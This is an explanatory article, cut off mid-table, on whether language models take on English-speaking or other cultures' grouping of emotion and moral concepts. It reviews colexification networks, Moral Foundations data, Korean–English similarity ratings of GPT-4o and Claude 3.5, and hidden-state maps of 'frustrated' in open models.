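# Whose emotional and moral concepts language models inherit from their training data

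## How emotion and moral concepts differ between cultures, and how a model could inherit them

The Persian word *ænduh* means both grief and regret. In the Sirkhi dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as similar to regret, while Dargwa speakers may think of it as similar to anxiety. Translating either word as "grief" is correct but doesn't show this difference.

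Psychologists, linguists and anthropologists have long studied these differences, which now matter for software too. A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its makers then train it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. People talk to these models about their feelings and quarrels in many languages, but the models' training text contains more English than any other language. A model that writes fluent Persian might therefore use Persian words for emotions but group those emotions as an English speaker would. Researchers can measure whether it does.

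They measure concept structure, meaning which concepts a person, a language or a model treats as close to one another and which as far apart. A bilingual dictionary can be correct in every entry and still miss this structure entirely, because it matches words one at a time and doesn't show how concepts relate to each other.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

The Persian and Dargwa words come from Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*. Earlier studies had mostly compared two groups of people or sampled industrialised nations, and their results depended on the method. Experiments that made people choose from a fixed list of emotions tended to find universality, while freer experiments found variation. Jackson and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no interviews.

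The researchers used colexification, the linguists' term for one word naming two concepts. *Do Words for Emotions Mean the Same Thing in Every Language?*, their account for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, gives the examples of Russian *ruka*, which names both the hand and the arm, and English "funny", which means both odd and humorous. Speakers often use one word for two concepts because they see the concepts as related. If that holds in general, a table of shared words is indirect evidence about how concepts are structured.

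The researchers took their table from a database of word lists covering 2,474 languages and 2,439 concepts, 24 of them emotions. They used it to build one network for all the languages together and one for each of 20 language families. Each point in a network is an emotion, and a line joins two emotions if at least one language has a single word for both. The line is heavier when more languages do this. An algorithm then divided each network into communities, which are clusters of emotions that share words with each other more than with emotions outside the cluster.

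The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two language families' groupings of the same 24 emotions are, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average across all pairs of families was 0.09. Sparse networks can artificially lower the index, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs of groupings that were more similar than expected by chance. The average rose to 0.22, which is still low. Agreement was a good deal higher for colour words, at 0.35 across all pairs and 0.41 across the restricted set.

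Emotion words overlap in meaning differently across language families. Anxiety is close in meaning to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages. Anger is related to envy in Nakh-Daghestanian languages such as Dargwa, and to hate, "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian languages of the Pacific and island Southeast Asia. Love is related to wanting and liking in Indo-European languages, while some Austronesian languages have a single word for love and pity.

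Geographic distance accounts for roughly 7% of this variation (its correlation with agreement was −0.26). Language families that are near each other group emotions more alike, as one would expect if neighbours borrow from one another or descend from common ancestors.

The same networks also have something in common. Jackson and colleagues asked 200 people online to rate each emotion on six scales, then tested how well each scale predicted the cluster an emotion fell into by dropping one scale at a time from a statistical model and measuring how much worse the model fitted. Dropping valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) worsened the fit most, by an average of 323.5 on the fit measure. Arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is, which the study calls activation) came next at 208.8. The other four scales had much smaller effects: 35.8 for approach versus avoidance, 30.3 for certainty,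 26.2 for dominance and 7.4 for sociality. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families the team could analyse this way, and arousal was the best in the other six. So languages nearly everywhere separate pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones and agitated feelings from calm ones, but they differ in how they group emotions within those divisions.

A single panel of raters supplied the valence of "love" for every language family, including those where the word for love also means pity, so the analysis cannot show whether the concept itself is less pleasant there. *Advancing the Database of Cross-Linguistic Colexifications with New Workflows and Data* (2025), which describes the newest version of the database, counts plain homophones as colexifications along with related meanings. English "bat", for example, counts because it names both the animal and the club. The same accident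 of sound is unlikely to recur across many unrelated languages, so homophones should have little effect on the global network, but they could distort a small family's network, where few languages support each link.

### Moral concerns

The best evidence on moral concepts comes from questionnaires, and much of it is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, moral judgment draws on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. All of them are available to every society, and each society builds its own morality from them. In American data, the five concerns form two clusters. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together.

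The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from 2011, had 30 items and worked poorly across cultures. Its validation relied heavily on visitors to an American academic website answering in English. A 27-country test published by Iurino and Saucier in 2020 found that response patterns differed too much between places for scores to be comparable. Some items were hard to translate. Researchers in Iran, for example, had trouble with one that calls acts wrong because they are "unnatural". Critics also objected that the questionnaire put two different ideas of fairness under one heading, that everybody should get the same and that whoever works harder should get more.

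In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues introduced a replacement questionnaire, the MFQ-2. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists have studied most. The MFQ-2 divides fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution), which makes six foundations with six items each. The team tested 116 candidate items on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and discarded the weak ones in stages. They then gave the remaining items to 3,902 people in 19 other countries, about 205 in each.

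The same six moral concerns turned up in all 19 samples, but the relations between them differed. In Belgium, how strongly people value equality is almost unrelated to how strongly they value proportionality (a correlation of −.04). In the United Arab Emirates the correlation is .47, so people who care about one tend to care about the other. The margins of error on the two figures are far from overlapping. A translator would use the same pair of words in both countries, so the translation would not show this difference.

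Atari and colleagues also drew networks, this time with foundations as points and statistical associations as lines. American answers to the MFQ-2 formed two clusters, one of care and equality and one of the other four foundations. Of the 19 nations, only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru showed two clusters, and in Peru equality was paired with purity. In the other 16, all six foundations formed one connected group. The American split therefore looks local, though psychologists had been treating it as a feature of human morality. This result is less firm than the Belgian and Emirati correlations, because the number of clusters among six points is a coarse measure to estimate from 205 people.

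However, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a 2019 paper by Doğruyol and colleagues, tested a short form of the older questionnaire in 30 societies and reported the same five factors in WEIRD and non-WEIRD ones. Atari and colleagues object that sorting societies into two groups hides the differences within each group. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can share a list of moral concerns but connect the items on it differently. The MFQ-2 data show both the shared concerns and the different connections.

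Answers in these data also differ between countries that share a language. People in Ireland, New Zealand, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all answered in English, but their average score for loyalty on a five-point scale ranged from 3.22 in New Zealand to 4.11 in Nigeria. "The English speaker's concept" is therefore a generalization across countries that differ, and in practice it usually means the concept held by Americans who take surveys. The other samples are selective too, because the researchers reached only people educated enough to complete a survey online, as PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) notes.

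Questionnaires of this sort tell respondents in advance what the moral concerns are. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) instead asked students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" Canadian and Australian students most often mentioned stealing and harming others, while students in Shanghai most often mentioned littering and spitting in the street. The frequencies with which students mentioned each kind of act correlated .89 between Vancouver and Melbourne, but only .07 between Vancouver and Shanghai.

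In a second study new participants saw the same 26 acts and chose a label for each: "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", or "not wrong at all". The percentages choosing "immoral" included these:

| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting on a public street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
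| Cheating on one's spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |

The 58% of Beijing students in the last row who didn't call killing immoral still called it wrong. They thought "immoral" didn't fit, perhaps because murder belongs to the criminal law and *daode*, the Chinese word for morality, concerns how a cultivated person behaves. A third study, with Americans and mainland Chinese, supports this. The more harmful Americans rated an act, the more of them called it immoral (a correlation of .92). Among the Chinese, the share calling an act immoral was closely related to how uncivilised they rated it (.83) and had little to do with harm (.27), even though the two groups largely agreed on which acts were harmful.

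When Buchtel and colleagues checked the translation of "immoral" with 47 bilingual students, 46 gave or chose *bu daode*, so a bad translation probably doesn't explain the difference between Chinese and Western answers. Students in Hong Kong also answered in Chinese, with the same word, but their answers fell between those from Beijing and the West, which suggests that the word alone did not determine the concept. This makes an unusually clear test for a language model. If a model is asked in Chinese for typical *bu daode* behaviour and lists theft and murder, it has translated the word correctly but used the Western concept.

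Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that beneath the variation between cultures morality is the same everywhere, because it consists of solutions to problems of cooperation that all human groups face. From game theory they derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting others' property. They predicted that every society would call all seven good. To test this, they collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, and coded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven as good or bad. Of 962 such judgments, 961 were positive. The exception was a report that people in Chuuk, in Micronesia, admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other passages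 about Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

The coding was generous. A mere mention of "property rights" in a paragraph counted as a positive judgment. Two of the three coders also wrote the study, and the material covered an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. Even so, the coders found no society that thought it bad to help kin, and generous coding is unlikely to have hidden one. The study does not cover how societies organise these values. People everywhere may approve of both deference and fairness but differ on whether the two belong together, which one gives way in a conflict, and whether breaching either is "immoral", "rude" or "criminal". Curry and colleagues found 18 passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, but they did not set out to rank the values.

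They also cite the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in many countries, whose answers from more than 65 societies suggest that people widely approve of helping their family. Researchers often use this survey as the human standard for language models, comparing a model's answers with a country's averages. But averages don't show how values relate to each other. A model could reproduce the average Emirati scores on equality and proportionality and still treat the two as unrelated, as a Belgian would.

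### How a model picks up concepts

A language model picks up a concept such as grief from the way people write about it, without being given a definition. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model processes a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. This happens billions of times. Words that fit the same gaps, such as "grief" and "sorrow" after "overcome with", change the parameters in similar ways, so the model comes to represent them similarly. If the people who wrote the text treat grief as close to regret, the model will represent the two as close, and so it inherits their concept structure without anyone having chosen it.

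A model trained on several languages uses the same parameters for all of them, so English could influence how it handles the others. When the model has seen the English pattern far more often than the Persian one, the easiest way to predict Persian text may be to map Persian words onto relations it has already learned from English. But Persian writers use *ænduh* as Persian speakers do, and a model that didn't learn this usage would predict their text a little worse. The balance between these two pressures is hard to work out from first principles, but it presumably depends on how much text there is in each language.

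W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites on 15 August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. These are shares of sites, so a one-page site counts as much as a newspaper's archive. Common Crawl, whose web archive is the raw material for many training sets, began a project in December 2024 to counter what it describes as an overrepresentation of English in its data.

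Model builders filter and reweight this material, and the resulting training mixtures vary widely. *MrBERT* (2026) describes a model that turns text into numerical representations rather than chatting. English made up 4.12 trillion of its 6.11 trillion training tokens, or 67%. Spanish was second with under 9%, and Welsh had about one token in 6,500. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses what it describes as a common mixture, with 36.9% English web text, 33.4% web text in 30 other languages combined, and the rest mathematics and code. English is therefore a little over half of the web text. The companies behind the most widely used chat models seldom publish such breakdowns.

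A language's percentage of the training data can also mislead about what a model has had the chance to learn. In one set of experiments, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) raised the English share from 20% to 60% by adding English and keeping the other languages at nearly the same size. Bengali fell from 1.6% of the mixture to 0.8%, but the models at both ends of the range were trained on the same 1.8 billion tokens of it. Concept structure should differ between those two models if it depends on Bengali's proportion relative to English, but not if it depends only on the amount of Bengali.

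Post-training turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example conversations, then has people or another model grade its answers, and adjusts the parameters to make highly graded answers more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but it directly affects what the model tells users. If graders follow guidelines that explain ethics in terms of harm, a model that learned the Beijing sense of *bu daode* from Chinese text might get lower grades for using it, and learn to answer in Chinese as it does in English. Graders from several countries might instead restore distinctions that pretraining blurred. Post-training might also change a model's answers while leaving its internal arrangement of concepts mostly the same, which is one reason researchers look inside models as well as asking them questions.

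### Reading concepts off a model's numbers

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. In real models these lists contain thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how the measurements work.

A model might represent grief as (4, 3), regret as (3, 4) and anxiety as (4, −3). Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their geometric lengths, which are all 5 here. The similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 for grief and regret, (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28 for grief and anxiety, and 0 for regret and anxiety. This model has the Persian arrangement, with grief next to regret. If the lists for regret and anxiety were swapped, it would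 have the Dargwa arrangement, with grief next to anxiety.

The individual numbers can't be compared across models, since another model may use different numbers for everything, but the table of similarities can. Researchers can compute this table for a model, build a matching one by asking people how alike they find each pair of emotions, and correlate the two. This is called representational similarity analysis. The tables for the toy Persian and Dargwa models have a correlation of about 0.05, although both models contain the same three concepts.

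A linear probe tests only whether the hidden states carry a particular piece of information. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy model, the second number is negative for anxiety and positive for the two quieter feelings, so a probe trained on labelled examples could put all its weight on that number and distinguish agitated feelings from calm ones. A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes. Researchers test that by altering the hidden states and observing how the output changes.

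Researchers can also test probes across languages. If a probe for pleasantness, trained on English sentences, works on Korean ones, then the model encodes pleasantness similarly in both languages. But a model that had learned Korean emotion concepts perfectly from Koreans would probably pass the same test, because Jackson and colleagues found that valence (pleasantness) helps structure emotion concepts in nearly every language family they examined. Passing therefore doesn't show that the model has imposed English structure on Korean. Researchers can tell whose structure a model has only by testing concepts that differ between populations.

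Models may relate emotional and moral concepts to each other as English speakers do, whatever language they are writing in, perhaps because they process other languages through an internal space that resembles English. If so, the similarities between a model's concepts, measured in Persian, would match American judgments better than Iranian ones. Alternatively, a model might relate concepts differently in each language, so that the concepts closest to "frustration" or "pride" would change with the language of the prompt and match the judgments of its speakers. A model might also have learned mainly what people everywhere share, such as the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant or the approval of helping kin, and little of what is specific to each culture.

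The remaining possibility is that a model organises its concepts in a way that no human population does, because it learns from a mixture of sources. Its training text combines writing by Nigerians and New Zealanders, and includes novels, advertisements and technical manuals. Post-training then adds the preferences of a company and its graders. Researchers need human data from several populations to recognise such a model, because one that doesn't match Americans might match another population.

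## Korean and English speakers compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5

English speakers place unhappiness near despair, hopelessness and devastation, while Korean speakers place it near more active feelings, such as anger and exasperation. Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, collected judgments of this kind from both groups and gave the same task to two chat models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The models' answers were closer to those of English speakers, even when the researchers asked in Korean. The size of the gap is uncertain because some of it may come from noise in the Korean data.

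### Comparing two tables of similarities

The study used 57 emotion concepts that psychologists often use. Kwon and colleagues recruited 839 native English speakers through Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and 369 native Korean speakers through a survey panel in Korea. The average age in both groups was about 40. Participants saw two emotion words at a time and rated their similarity from 0 (completely different) to 100 (very similar). The 57 concepts make 1,596 pairs, too many for one person to rate, so each English speaker rated 30 random pairs and each Korean speaker rated 60. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each pair to build a full table of similarities for each language.

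They compared the tables using representational similarity analysis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method for neuroscientists who compare brain activity with computer models. The method uses translation only to match each pair in one table with its counterpart in the other. The analyst must assume that *sŭlpŭm* is the nearest Korean counterpart of "sadness", but not that the two words mean exactly the same. Any difference in meaning will appear in how similar each word is to the other 56.

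Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks instead of raw values, because two sets of measurements may be spread differently across the scale. Suppose English speakers rate three pairs at 90, 50 and 10, while Korean speakers rate them at 70, 55 and 40. The Korean ratings cover a narrower range, but the order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. If the Korean speakers reversed the order of the last two pairs, the correlation would fall to 0.5. To check whether a correlation could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the emotion labels in one table thousands of times, recomputing the correlation each time, and counts how often the shuffled labels do as well as the real ones.

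The English and Korean tables have a rank correlation of 0.72, far above what shuffling produces. They share about 52% of their variation (0.72 squared), and Kwon and colleagues take the other 48% as a sign of patterns specific to each language. Both groups separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, as Jackson and colleagues' work on shared words would predict. They agreed almost exactly that fear and nostalgia are unlike (0.106 in Korean and 0.107 in English, on a scale from 0 to 1) and that peace and triumph are moderately alike (0.502 in both).

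Korean and English speakers disagreed most about four pairs of emotions. Korean speakers rated happiness and regret as moderately similar, and likewise boredom and horror, while English speakers rated both pairs as rather dissimilar. English speakers saw more similarity between guilt and shame, and between awe and joy, than Korean speakers did. The emotions with the weakest ties to all the others were mostly pleasant states in English, such as relief and amusement, and mostly feelings about other people in Korean, including contempt, envy and jealousy.

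### The models' ratings

Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 equivalent instructions in English and Korean. Each model rated every pair ten times in each language, at a setting that lets its answers vary. The researchers averaged the ten ratings and correlated the averages with both human tables. They also fitted a regression that predicts a model's rating of a pair from the English and Korean speakers' ratings. Each coefficient measures how much the model's rating rises with one group's rating when the other group's stays the same.

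| Model and language of the prompt | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers | English coefficient | Korean coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.908 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.697 | 0.366 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.960 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.680 | 0.438 |

The rows for English prompts are unsurprising. English speakers correlate with Korean speakers at about 0.72, so a model that answers in English roughly as English speakers do will too. The rows for Korean prompts matter more. Both models shifted towards the Korean ratings but stayed closer to the English ones. Their Korean answers were also closer to their own English answers (0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Claude 3.5) than to those of Korean speakers.

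The raw correlations make the shift hard to judge, since anything that resembles the English table will also resemble the Korean table to some degree. A partial correlation removes this overlap. Kwon and colleagues do not report partial correlations, but their published figures are enough for a separate calculation. With Korean prompts, GPT-4o correlates 0.75 with Korean speakers. Its resemblance to English speakers would by itself produce a correlation of 0.88 × 0.72 = 0.634. The difference, divided by a term that puts it back on the usual scale, is the partial correlation:

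(0.75 − 0.634) / √((1 − 0.88²) × (1 − 0.72²)) = 0.116 / 0.330 = 0.35

The same calculation for English prompts gives 0.19, so GPT-4o's answers reflect more of what is distinctive in the Korean speakers' ratings when it answers in Korean. Its partial correlation with English speakers falls from 0.82 to 0.74, which is still about twice its partial correlation with Korean speakers. Claude 3.5 shifts somewhat more. Its partial correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.41 with Korean speakers and falls from 0.85 to 0.74 with English speakers. The inputs have only two decimals, so the smaller of these figures could be off by a few hundredths.

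A model that shifted completely, reproducing the Korean table exactly, would correlate at 0.72 with English speakers. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.88, about a sixth of the way to 0.72, and Claude 3.5's fell about a quarter of the way.

The close match between the two models is weaker confirmation than it looks. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how well language models agree with each other about emotion concepts with how well random groups of people do. The models, including those from different families, agreed more than the people did on all 15 emotion categories studied. A likely reason is that the models learned from much of the same text. If so, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may share a bias from that text, and a third model of the same kind would add little confirmation.

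### Translation and noise

Kwon and colleagues chose the concepts in English for an earlier study and then had them translated. Twenty-five translators worked independently and agreed with each other 66.5% of the time on average. Four bilingual experts then settled the wording by majority. Because the list began in English, it leaves out any Korean emotion that has no English name. *EVOKE* (Jung, Shin and Bergen, 2026), a dictionary-like dataset of emotion vocabulary, lists 1,427 Korean words, 51 of which have no single-word English equivalent. One is *taptaphada*, which means feeling dissatisfied and uncomfortable because someone else's behaviour or the situation makes one's expectations hard to meet. Another 38% of the Korean words have two or more English equivalents, so a translator has to choose among them.

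The two problems probably distort the results in opposite directions. Leaving out words like *taptaphada* removes the part of the vocabulary where Korean and English are likely to differ most, so the true gap between the groups may be wider than 0.72 implies. Imperfect translation could make the gap look wider than it is. For example, the adjective *pukkŭrŏpta* means both "shy" and "shameful". If the experiment's Korean word for shame had a similar range, Korean speakers would have had good reason to rate it further from guilt, and the difference would reflect the choice of word more than how Koreans understand shame.

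Noise is a more serious problem. Each pair's average comes from about 16 ratings in English and 14 in Korean. Random error lowers correlations, so if the Korean averages contain more of it, any model will seem closer to English speakers than it is. Nili and colleagues deal with this by estimating a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect model would reach given the error in the data. They also warn that comparisons between tables with different amounts of noise "should not be formally interpreted". Kwon and colleagues report no noise ceiling for either group, but they could estimate one by randomly splitting each group's participants in half and correlating the two resulting tables.

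The Korean ratings in particular may be less reliable, because each Korean participant rated twice as many pairs as an English speaker, and tired or careless people answer more randomly. Random answers pull an average towards the middle of the scale, and the largest disagreements between the groups seem to fit this pattern. Korean speakers gave moderate ratings to happiness and regret, which English speakers rated low, and to some pairs that English speakers rated high. A cultural habit of avoiding the ends of the scale could also produce moderate ratings, but it would mostly preserve their order and so have little effect on a rank correlation.

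Noise in the Korean table could explain why the models' Korean answers match English speakers more closely than Korean speakers, but it more likely explains part of the gap than all of it. Reliability is the share of variation in a set of averages that would recur with a new group of people, and a correlation with those averages cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. Claude 3.5 correlates 0.93 with the English table, so that table's reliability must be at least 0.93², or about 0.86. Assuming it is 0.90, noise would explain the whole gap for Claude if the Korean table's reliability were about 0.69, and for GPT-4o if it were about 0.65. Since the two tables have nearly the same number of ratings per pair, single Korean ratings would need to be less than half as reliable as single English ones, which is possible but would be a large difference.

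The Korean table can't be just a noisy copy of the English one, though. Switching to Korean prompts lowered both models' correlation with English speakers and raised their correlation with Korean speakers. If the Korean table contained only English structure plus random error, both correlations would have fallen. So the models have learned something distinctively Korean, but it is unclear how much they have missed. If the Korean table's reliability is, say, 0.75, a model with perfectly Korean concepts would correlate 0.83 with the English ratings instead of 0.72, and GPT-4o's shift would cover more than a third of the distance instead of a sixth.

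### Earlier models and other languages

Two years earlier, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, had reached a similar conclusion by examining a model's internal representations. They compared XLM-RoBERTa, which turns text in many languages into lists of numbers, with models that had each learned mainly one language. For 271 emotions, they computed the distances from each emotion to all the others and correlated these distances across languages. Between separate English and non-English models, the average correlation was 0.22 for Spanish, 0.21 for Chinese and 0.06 for Japanese. Within the multilingual model, it was 0.63, 0.44 and 0.49 respectively. They concluded that training on many languages together anchors the other languages' emotions to English.

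In the Korean study, English and Korean speakers correlate at 0.72, so a correlation of about 0.5 between English and Japanese isn't obviously too high. This comparison is loose, because the two studies use different measures and languages. The figure of 0.06 looks stranger, because it would mean that English and Japanese emotions have almost nothing in common. The single-language models came from different teams and learned from different text, which could make their results differ for reasons unrelated to culture. Without human ratings, a rise in similarity could mean either that the multilingual model imposed English structure or that it found real common structure the smaller models had missed.

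Havaldar and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 everyday situations, such as when guests keep their shoes on in the house. They asked either in English, with a sentence like "You live in China", or in the country's language without that sentence. Two volunteers for each of four languages scored how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say. Answers for China and Japan scored worse when the question was in Chinese or Japanese than when it was in English with the country named. In one example, GPT-4 answered in Japanese that confronting a friend at the friend's house would be fun and exciting. The Japanese question used *taiketsu*, which can also mean facing off in a contest, so the translation may partly explain the answer.

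Nobody seems to have repeated the Korean experiment with the much stronger models of 2026, or with a third language. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest test in Chinese. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of simpler features, on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It then used these features to predict people's ratings of valence (how pleasant) and arousal (how activated) for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did. However, a predictor fitted to one language did worse on the other, which suggests that the models also encode something specific to each. This is only weak evidence about whose concepts the models have, because people in most cultures share the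 dimensions of valence and arousal.

A model can also differ from English speakers without resembling Koreans more closely. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional models rate women than men, and compared this gap with the actual difference between women and men in each country. The human gap is 0.98 standard deviations in the United States and 0.41 in Korea. The largest model gap, from a model trained mainly on English and prompted in Korean, was about five times the Korean figure and twice the American one. Emotion similarity ratings show no departure this large. A calculation from the published correlations suggests that the English and Korean ratings together account for about 80% of the variation in GPT-4o's Korean answers. The remaining 20% includes noise in the human ratings as well as anything peculiar to the model.

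Models trained on a more even mix of Korean and English might do better, and Kwon and colleagues plan to test some trained mainly on Korean. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) has already examined how models from the EXAONE and Kanana families, trained only on Korean and English text, represent emotion words. The study put emotion adjectives from *EVOKE* into the frame "I am X" and measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words with no translation tended to be further from their nearest neighbour than words with one. This held for Korean words in 94% of the 4,000 versions of the analysis and for English words in 97%. A classifier built on these distances identified 18 of the 19 untranslatable Korean adjectives, but it also flagged some words that have translations.

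So these models do not simply store *taptaphada* under the closest English word. But its distance from English doesn't show whether the models place it among other Korean emotions where a Korean speaker would. Checking that requires a map of emotions within each language. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) builds such maps from hidden states and finds meaningful differences between languages.

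## Emotion words inside three open models in four languages

English speakers use "frustrated" for something close to anger, while Spanish speakers use *frustrado* for something closer to discouragement, even though the words share a Latin root and dictionaries translate each as the other. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Jennifer Ries, Nicholas Deas and Kathleen McKeown found some differences like this one inside language models. That is surprising because in the Korean experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rated emotions much as English speakers do, even when the researchers asked in Korean.

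Ries and colleagues examined three open models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, Ministral-3-8B from the French company Mistral, and Gemma-3-12B from Google. All three are small by current standards. The companies don't publish the mix of languages in their training data, but the researchers infer that Qwen learned from a lot of Chinese text and Ministral mainly from European languages.

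### Building a map of 200 emotion words

The words come from personal stories posted on sites such as Reddit and YouTube, in which the writer names a feeling in a phrase like "I feel uplifted". For each language (English, Spanish, French and Mandarin), the researchers took the 200 feelings that writers named most often and up to 20 stories for each feeling, or about 4,000 stories per language. Each language therefore has its own list of feelings, whereas the Korean experiment used a translated English list.

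Ries and colleagues cut each story down to the sentence that names the feeling and the sentences on either side, then ran it through the model and recorded the hidden state of the feeling word at each layer. A few of the numbers in a hidden state tend to be far larger than the rest and would dominate any comparison, so they rescaled all of them to have the same average and spread. They then averaged over each word's stories to get one list of numbers per word, and computed the cosine similarity for each of the 19,900 pairs of words in a language.

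The resulting network is like those Jackson and colleagues built from shared words, but here a heavy line between two emotions means the model represents them similarly. To find communities, the researchers kept the strongest fifth of the lines and applied the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every word in its own community, then moves words one at a time into a neighbour's community whenever this increases the share of the network's weight inside communities relative to what chance would produce. It then treats each community as a single point and repeats the process until nothing improves. In Qwen, this produced recognisable groups of pleasant and unpleasant feelings in all four languages.

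### Leaning towards a language family

Jackson and colleagues had made one network for the Indo-European family, which includes English, Spanish and French, and another for the Sino-Tibetan family, which includes Mandarin. Ries and colleagues used both as human standards. They matched the models' words to Jackson's 24 concepts, so that "annoyed", "furious" and "pissed" all counted as anger. For each language, they took the average similarity between pairs of words whose concepts share a community in a family's network, and subtracted the average for pairs whose concepts don't. The higher this score, the more closely the model's grouping of words matches that family's.

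In all three models, English, Spanish and French fit the Indo-European grouping better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan one, than Mandarin did. A test against random shuffles of the community labels gave p-values of 0.011 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.031 for Ministral. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the labels made no difference.

The p-values show that the Mandarin map differs from the other three in the expected direction, but not that it matches the Sino-Tibetan network better than the Indo-European one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that English scores 0.10 against the Indo-European network and 0.04 against the Sino-Tibetan one, while Mandarin scores 0.08 and 0.06. The test succeeds because the gap is 0.06 for English and only 0.02 for Mandarin, yet Mandarin still matches the Indo-European network better than that of its own family. The three models are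 also not three independent confirmations, since all of them processed the same stories and the researchers matched words to concepts in the same way each time.

### "Frustrated" and "proud"

Single words give a more concrete test if someone has measured what people mean by them. Soriano and Ogarkova (2025), in *The meaning of ‘frustration’ across languages*, asked native speakers of four languages to rate anger words on 95 features, such as how a person feeling that way would stand and whether somebody else caused the feeling. The ratings for "frustration" correlated with those for typical anger words at 0.746 in English ("angry"), 0.590 in French (*colère*) and 0.271 in Spanish (*ira*). Speakers of Spanish, French and German associate frustration with feeling weak and lowering the head, while English speakers associate it with talking loudly and lifting the chin.

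Soriano and Ogarkova found the same thing in published text. They counted the metaphors in a thousand examples of each word. English writers used almost the same metaphors for "frustration" and "anger" (a correlation of 0.918), but Spanish writers more often described *frustración* as an illness or an opponent, and *ira* as a fire or a kind of insanity.

The five words closest to "frustrated" in each model, translated into English and with the nearest first, were these:

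| Model | English "frustrated" | French *frustré* | Spanish *frustrado* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | annoyed, irritated, upset, angry, furious | offended, irritated, disappointed, helpless, furious | discouraged, desperate, distressed, annoyed, disappointed |
| Ministral | annoyed, irritated, disappointed, angry, upset | offended, furious, disappointed, depressed, irritated | distressed, discouraged, annoyed, desperate, disappointed |
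| Gemma | annoyed, irritated, upset, disappointed, angry | irritated, depressed, offended, disgusted, furious | distressed, discouraged, desperate, overwhelmed, annoyed |

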